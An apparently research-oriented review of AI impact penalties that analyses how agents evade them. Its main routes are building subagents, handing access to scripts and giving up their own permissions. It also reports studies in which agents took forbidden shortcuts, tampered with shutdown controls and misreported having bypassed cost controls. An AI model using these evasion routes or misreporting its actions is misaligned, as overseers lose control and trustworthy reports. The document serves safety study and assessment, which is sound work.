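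This approach depends on the choice of variables. They have to be so broad and varied that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. They also can't be too close to the AI. Its own electricity use would immediately show that it was on, but the whole country's consumption might work if the AI's share is too small to detect. The variables don't need exact meanings. A designer can define the stock exchange figure as the signal on a particular wire, even though that wire would carry noise in a world without a stock exchange.

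Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set every variable to its expected value. The method is meant to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes. That works only if every route to such control disturbs some listed variable along the way, and nobody can check this for a list of billions of variables. For example, a subagent that learns to teleport in an empty corridor disturbs nothing on the list unless the list includes the corridor.

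The paper also proposes a measure that needs no list. An impartial observer, say fifty years from now, receives random pieces of data about the world and tries to work out whether the AI was switched on. The more data the observer needs before the odds reach ten to one, the lower the AI's impact. An AI that reorganised the world would leave traces everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an observer with unlimited intelligence and complete data might detect any AI, however little it did.

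Measures like these also count the effects that the designer wants. Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest remedy is to exempt the AI's output message from the penalty. This blocks other routes to influence but doesn't make the message safe. In a more careful version, the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, a random device picks the stock. The penalty compares only those worlds in which someone later announces that the chosen stock beat all the others. Without the AI, this would happen one time in a thousand, so such a world isn't especially strange, and the AI has to keep everything else close to it.

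Another proposed scheme uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each AI supplies one coordinate, and its objective covers only worlds where the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI counts its own answer as harmless. When both are on, the laser hits and deflects the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.

All of these penalties rely on the AI's own probability estimates. An AI that can modify itself might change the part that produces those estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against defining the estimate as the output of a particular box, since the AI could physically alter the box.

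### Comparing with the previous state, or with nothing

A designer could also avoid simulating inaction by comparing the world after each action with the world just before it. Turner liked this idea but believed it gives an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. Just before the action, the agent is running and could keep itself running. With the earlier auxiliary reward for staying switched on, the agent's attainable utility falls from 10 to 0 when it lets someone switch it off, so a two-sided penalty for cooperating would be 10. An increase-only penalty would be 0.

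Armstrong also objected that when a reward depends on the time, the comparison counts changes the agent didn't cause. If an auxiliary reward of 1 becomes available at noon, an agent's attainable utility is 0.590 five steps before noon and 0.656 one step later, so it would incur a penalty of 0.066 for standing still. Another of Armstrong's objections was that the comparison doesn't stop the agent from creating a subagent. In the red-button grid, an idle agent is eight moves from the red button before and after every step of the subagent's walk.

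Koen Holtman considered removing the comparison. He described the loophole in Turner's penalty as building a subagent slightly worse than the agent at an auxiliary goal and setting it loose. He thought the main cause was the term for what the agent could achieve after a no-op. Without that term, though, the agent would have a reason to stop any human in its environment from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal, which he considered bad.

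Removing the comparison with inaction brings back the interference with people that the baseline was supposed to prevent. Suppose a person is three moves from the red button and about to press it. The agent could get the button pressed just by waiting, so its attainable utility is at least 0.729. With the inaction baseline, the person is just as close to the button in the comparison state, so the two values cancel. Without a comparison, the agent's penalty is the full 0.729, and it can reduce the penalty by blocking the person's way.

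Turner agreed only in part. He said the change would stop people from actually pursuing the auxiliary goal if the agent can observe the whole world, but he thought it was a pretty decent idea if the agent sees only part of it. Even so, removing the term doesn't deal with a subagent that ignores the agent's orders, because such a subagent still adds nothing to the agent's own attainable utility. The agent can lower its penalty further by having the subagent dismantle it.

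### Restricting what the agent may build

The penalty fails when the agent builds something. Adding the subagent's own power to the penalty runs into the boulder problem, but a designer might instead penalise the building directly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes this approach with corrigible agents, which accept correction from their designers. It requires every agent they create, and every agent those create in turn, to be corrigible too. The agent's reward includes a penalty for any action that creates an agent without this property.

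The analysis assumes that the designer already has a list of actions that create new agents. It leaves a full definition of these actions to others, and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction. This would cover an obvious case for current AI systems, but not the robot in the short corridor, which follows a fixed program and involves no training.

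Ranking low impact strictly above the task doesn't solve this problem either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) uses this ranking, so no amount of task reward can make up for a higher impact penalty. But if a subagent can keep the low-impact term at its best value, an agent with this ranking has more reason to build one than an agent that could trade a small penalty for a large reward. Nayebi's other objectives would have to prevent it from building the subagent.

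### The repairs side by side

| Repair | Loophole it closes | Loophole it leaves | Information it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction baseline | offsetting | any subagent, once the agent is idle | the effect of one no-op from the previous state |
| Stepwise baseline with no-op rollouts | subagents that will bring about an auxiliary reward | subagents that gain power without doing so | a forecast of long runs of no-ops, including what the subagent will do |
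| Task reward as the auxiliary reward | gaining ability at the task while ability at a separate auxiliary goal stays level | subagents that make a one-turn pause free; side effects unrelated to the task | how well the agent could do its own task from each state |
| Twenty billion questions with the inaction baseline | acting through a subagent to avoid the penalty | power that no chosen variable registers | a vast list of variables and their probabilities in a world without the AI |
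| Comparison with the previous state | none involving subagents | subagents; resisting shutdown if losses count | the state before each action |
| No comparison state | matching a subagent's help to the no-op value | subagents that ignore the agent's orders; obstructing capable people | attainable utility in the present state |
| Penalty on creating agents that resist correction | known ways of creating such agents | anything missing from the list | a list of the actions that create them |

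## Whether the failure matters for AI agents in use

Armstrong's argument is about an idealised robot that always finds the best plan available. The loophole matters in a real system only if the system chooses its actions by planning for the penalised reward. The system must also be able to start something that acts without it, or to restrict its own later choices. Finally, extra power must help with its task, because otherwise the penalty rarely hinders it.

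Most AI agents now in use are language models connected to tools such as a terminal, a browser or an email account. For these agents, the assumption about delegation is the easiest to accept.

### Starting processes and giving up access

An agent with a terminal can schedule a script, launch another copy of a model with a prompt, or leave instructions where a later session will read them. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites earlier tests in which leading models acquired resources, deployed computing power and copied out model weights when a prompt or supporting software pushed them to.

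An agent can also restrict itself easily. Suppose a penalty measures how much customer data an agent could read or alter. The agent writes a script to do its job, has the password sent directly to the script, and gives up its own permission to edit the script. The script now has full access, while the agent can do little more than if it had stayed idle. This takes a few commands and none of the careful assembly that Armstrong's robot needed.

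This only shows that language-model agents could use the loophole. Whether they would depends on what training has made them want.

### Reward as a goal or as training

In 2020 Turner wrote about reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals. He later called this a misconception and argued that a reward during training acts more like a learning rate, because it determines how strongly each experience changes the network. If a robot gets a reward for picking up trash, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise trash, approach it and put it away. The trained robot may then go after trash without seeking the reward.

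A designer who subtracts an impact penalty from the reward during training can't assume that the trained agent will try to keep the penalty low, which weakens the case for the penalty. The agent will have whatever habits the penalty strengthened in the situations it met in training, such as keeping away from red buttons, and those habits may not stop it from gaining a different kind of power.

It weakens Armstrong's argument as well, since an agent that doesn't care about the penalty has no reason to search for a way around it. Training could still produce the same behaviour by accident. If an agent happens to hand a job to a script and scores better, training will make it do so more often. An agent could easily stumble on a scheduled script, though it is unlikely to find the elaborate program in the teleporter example this way.

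Turner's later view doesn't affect the inequalities between the agent's penalty and the pair's, because they describe what the penalty measures, whatever drives the agent. The view also doesn't help much when a program calculates the penalty while the agent is running and picks the action with the best score, because that program does maximise the score.

Others dispute the view itself. Turner claims that reward becomes the optimization target only under narrow conditions, while the writer Gwern replies that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts the two positions.

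*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents describing two authorities with different preferences, then observed whose preferences the models followed. They used fine-tuning because putting the same information in a prompt might have made the models suspect a test. When they applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through a training run that included no safety training, the models often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers.

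That is closer to treating reward as a goal than we would expect from Turner's account, at least for models without safety training. But doing what a grader likes takes far less planning than designing a subagent that keeps a penalty at zero.

### Whether power is worth having

Turner's theorem on power-seeking says that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Philosophers have since argued about how much this predicts.

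In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a qualified version of the claim that they will. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He models an agent with unknown goals by drawing its goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. If one option offers every lottery that another does and others too, this agent is more likely than not to choose the larger option. If that option expands the set in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

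Most real choices involve trade-offs, which may make it impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to ½ and leave the others at ⅙ each. The table shows the expected value of each option for two kinds of agent.

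| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If only one outcome is bad for an agent, it will favor the option that makes that outcome less likely, while an agent for which only one outcome is good will favor the option that makes that one more likely. Nobody can predict which option an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

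The example is also a problem for attainable utility, which reduces power to a number, because the result depends on the designer's choice of auxiliary rewards. Moving from the right-hand option to the left-hand one counts as a gain in power if each reward describes one outcome to avoid, but as a loss if each describes one outcome to achieve.

Tarsney thinks the argument from power predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would make such power attractive. The argument may predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals are far from having such power and seeking power is risky.

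Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He points out that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He holds that an argument supporting fears of catastrophe has to establish what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

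Thorstad doesn't think Turner's theorem establishes this. The theorem is mostly about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to take resources from others. The theorem also relies on counting the reward functions produced by swapping one function's rewards between states in every possible way, most of which favour keeping options open. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and that training doesn't shuffle values at random. For example, if a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, it isn't just luck that those numbers aren't reversed.

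In one objection, he replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the real world, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger is this easy to remove, or the number of options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. The results from the off-switch grids had a similar weakness because they depended on how each grid represented a shutdown.

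These objections don't remove the loophole, which requires a much weaker assumption than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agent in the red-button grid builds a subagent only to finish its task without a penalty. Thorstad casts doubt on how bad the consequences would be and on how much designers need to limit an agent's power.

He also asked GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence of how it would act, because a model's account of its behaviour can differ from what it does.

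### How often agents take shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested agents' behavior directly with seven tasks for an agent with terminal access, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to finish some analyses before its machine is decommissioned, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls.

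Each task had eight versions, and ten models ran three times on every version, for 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the files and services, so the score didn't rely on the model's own report. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, a count that includes two manual corrections. The counts below are calculated from the published totals and differences between versions.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
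|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Agent is told it is being watched | 6 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Success is described as critical | 4 |
| Critical, with a threat to the agent's existence | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Eighteen of the 86 cases therefore broke no rule. Raising the stakes made almost no difference, while blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

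The result for blocked routes is the most relevant to impact penalties, because a heavy penalty also makes the ordinary way of doing a task unattractive, which is when Armstrong's robot starts building. The comparison is loose, since these models weren't working under an impact penalty. The researchers also didn't find coherent strategic planning against users. In a detailed review, they judged that 83 of the 86 cases were real shortcuts towards the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, blocked tasks led to shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the agent of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving it an approved way to report the problem.

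Some agents also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the cost controls on a training run and then wrote that it had avoided bypassing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, but the mismatches are a good reason not to rely on GPT-4o's answer about tumours.

The tasks provide little evidence about subagents, because none involves several agents working together. The closest is a customer-support task in which the shortcut is to leave hidden notes for future sessions. That task and three others accounted for only 13 of the 86 cases.

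Other measurements depend on the experimental set-up. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a March 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues as the closest to theirs. It found low rates of scheming in realistic settings, but they were highly sensitive to prompt wording that encouraged the model to act independently. Earlier experiments found that models often sabotaged their own shutdown during simple maths tasks, but a later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. The studies count different things, so their rates can't be compared directly.

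### Comparisons with doing nothing in recent designs

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* contains one of the more developed recent versions of Turner's penalty. The agent can't see the whole state of the world, so the penalty works with its beliefs. If $b$ is the agent's present belief and $b'$ its belief after an action, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\bigl[u^{(i)}(S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\bigl[u^{(i)}(S)\bigr]\Bigr|$$

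where each of the $k$ auxiliary functions $u^{(i)}$ gives a state a score between 0 and 1. Suppose one function is 1 when the off switch works, and an action lowers the agent's confidence in the switch from 0.95 to 0.80. If two other functions stay the same, the penalty is 0.15 divided by 3, or 0.05.

The no-op in this formula leaves the world exactly as it is by definition, so the penalty compares the world after an action with the world just before it. As with other comparisons of that kind, a subagent can get around the penalty if the auxiliary functions describe what the first agent can do. It can't get around a function that describes a fact about the world, such as whether the switch works, because the penalty counts a broken switch no matter who broke it.

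The penalty ranks fourth among the agent's five objectives, below waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch available and telling the truth, and above only the task. The main protection against subagents therefore comes from other parts of the design. The agent has an explicit "spawn" action for starting a new process, the state includes a description of every active subagent, and each subagent must inherit the same five objectives. The agent is also supposed to ask a person before it spawns anything.

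Having subagents inherit the penalty helps only if the copied penalty refers to the subagent's own abilities, rather than to its maker's as in Armstrong's teleporter example. The rule also has to detect when the agent creates a subagent, which is easy if the subagent is a copy of the agent and harder if it is a script or a colleague the agent has persuaded to help. An attacker might also overwrite a subagent's objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

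The stepwise baseline is also still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, the 2025 gridworld study, adopts it partly because it guarantees no penalty for doing nothing. An idle agent with a running subagent exploits this same property. The agent in this study can only move, smash water vats or do nothing, so it cannot delegate, and its penalty counts only losses. The results do show that such a penalty can fail to produce helpful behavior. In a simple grid with a person trapped in a vat, an agent with the penalty rescued the person about 0.3% of the time. Adding a reward based on empathy raised this to 99.8%.

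*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the baseline comparison to language-model agents. Its method penalises an action when several overseers score it differently from how they score a cautious default, such as doing nothing.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) limits an agent's power without a do-nothing baseline. It describes a filter for agents that get tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The paper defines an agent's power in a state as the set of tools available there. When the agent proposes a tool call, the filter predicts the resulting state and blocks the call if that state is unsafe. Otherwise it removes any tool that would lead from the new state to an unsafe one. In the paper's example, an agent with an administrator account disables a firewall to keep its access. If the filter removes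 the tool for disabling the firewall, the agent configures specific ports instead.

The filter uses no baseline, so a subagent has no comparison to distort. But the filter limits only one agent's tools. A script on another machine may never request tools from this server, so when the agent starts the script, the filter would have to predict what it will do.

### Checks for anyone assessing a penalty

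An assessor should first check whether the test world allows delegation. If the agent can only move and push things, a good result doesn't show whether it would use subagents. A better test gives the agent the parts of a second robot, or permission to schedule scripts, and makes delegation useful for the task. The assessor can then repeat the test at several penalty weights. If delegation becomes more common as the weight rises, as it does in the red-button grid, the penalty is probably causing it.

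The assessor also needs a record of the power of everything the agent starts. The boulder problem makes a general definition of a subagent difficult, but the builder of a test world knows which objects are robots, and a software test can log each process, account and password that the agent creates. Halfway through a run, the assessor can estimate the combined excess power of the agent and everything in the log by copying the world, reprogramming everything in the log to pursue one auxiliary reward together with the agent, and measuring how well they do. An easier method is to stop the agent and see what continues without it, but this misses any power that a subagent holds and doesn't use. Neither method will detect a person whom the agent has persuaded to help, unless the assessor also logs the agent's messages.

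Timing can provide another clue. Suppose an agent gives up a password at 10:00 and a script that it can no longer edit starts moving money at 10:01. The agent's measured ability has fallen just before its influence rises, as it would if the agent were restricting itself to avoid the penalty. But the agent may simply be following good security practice by giving up access it doesn't need. Running the test again without the penalty helps distinguish these explanations, because an agent with ordinary security habits should still give up the password. Steady measured ability is not reassuring, since the agent's attainable utility in the first red-button grid never changed while its subagent walked past the button.
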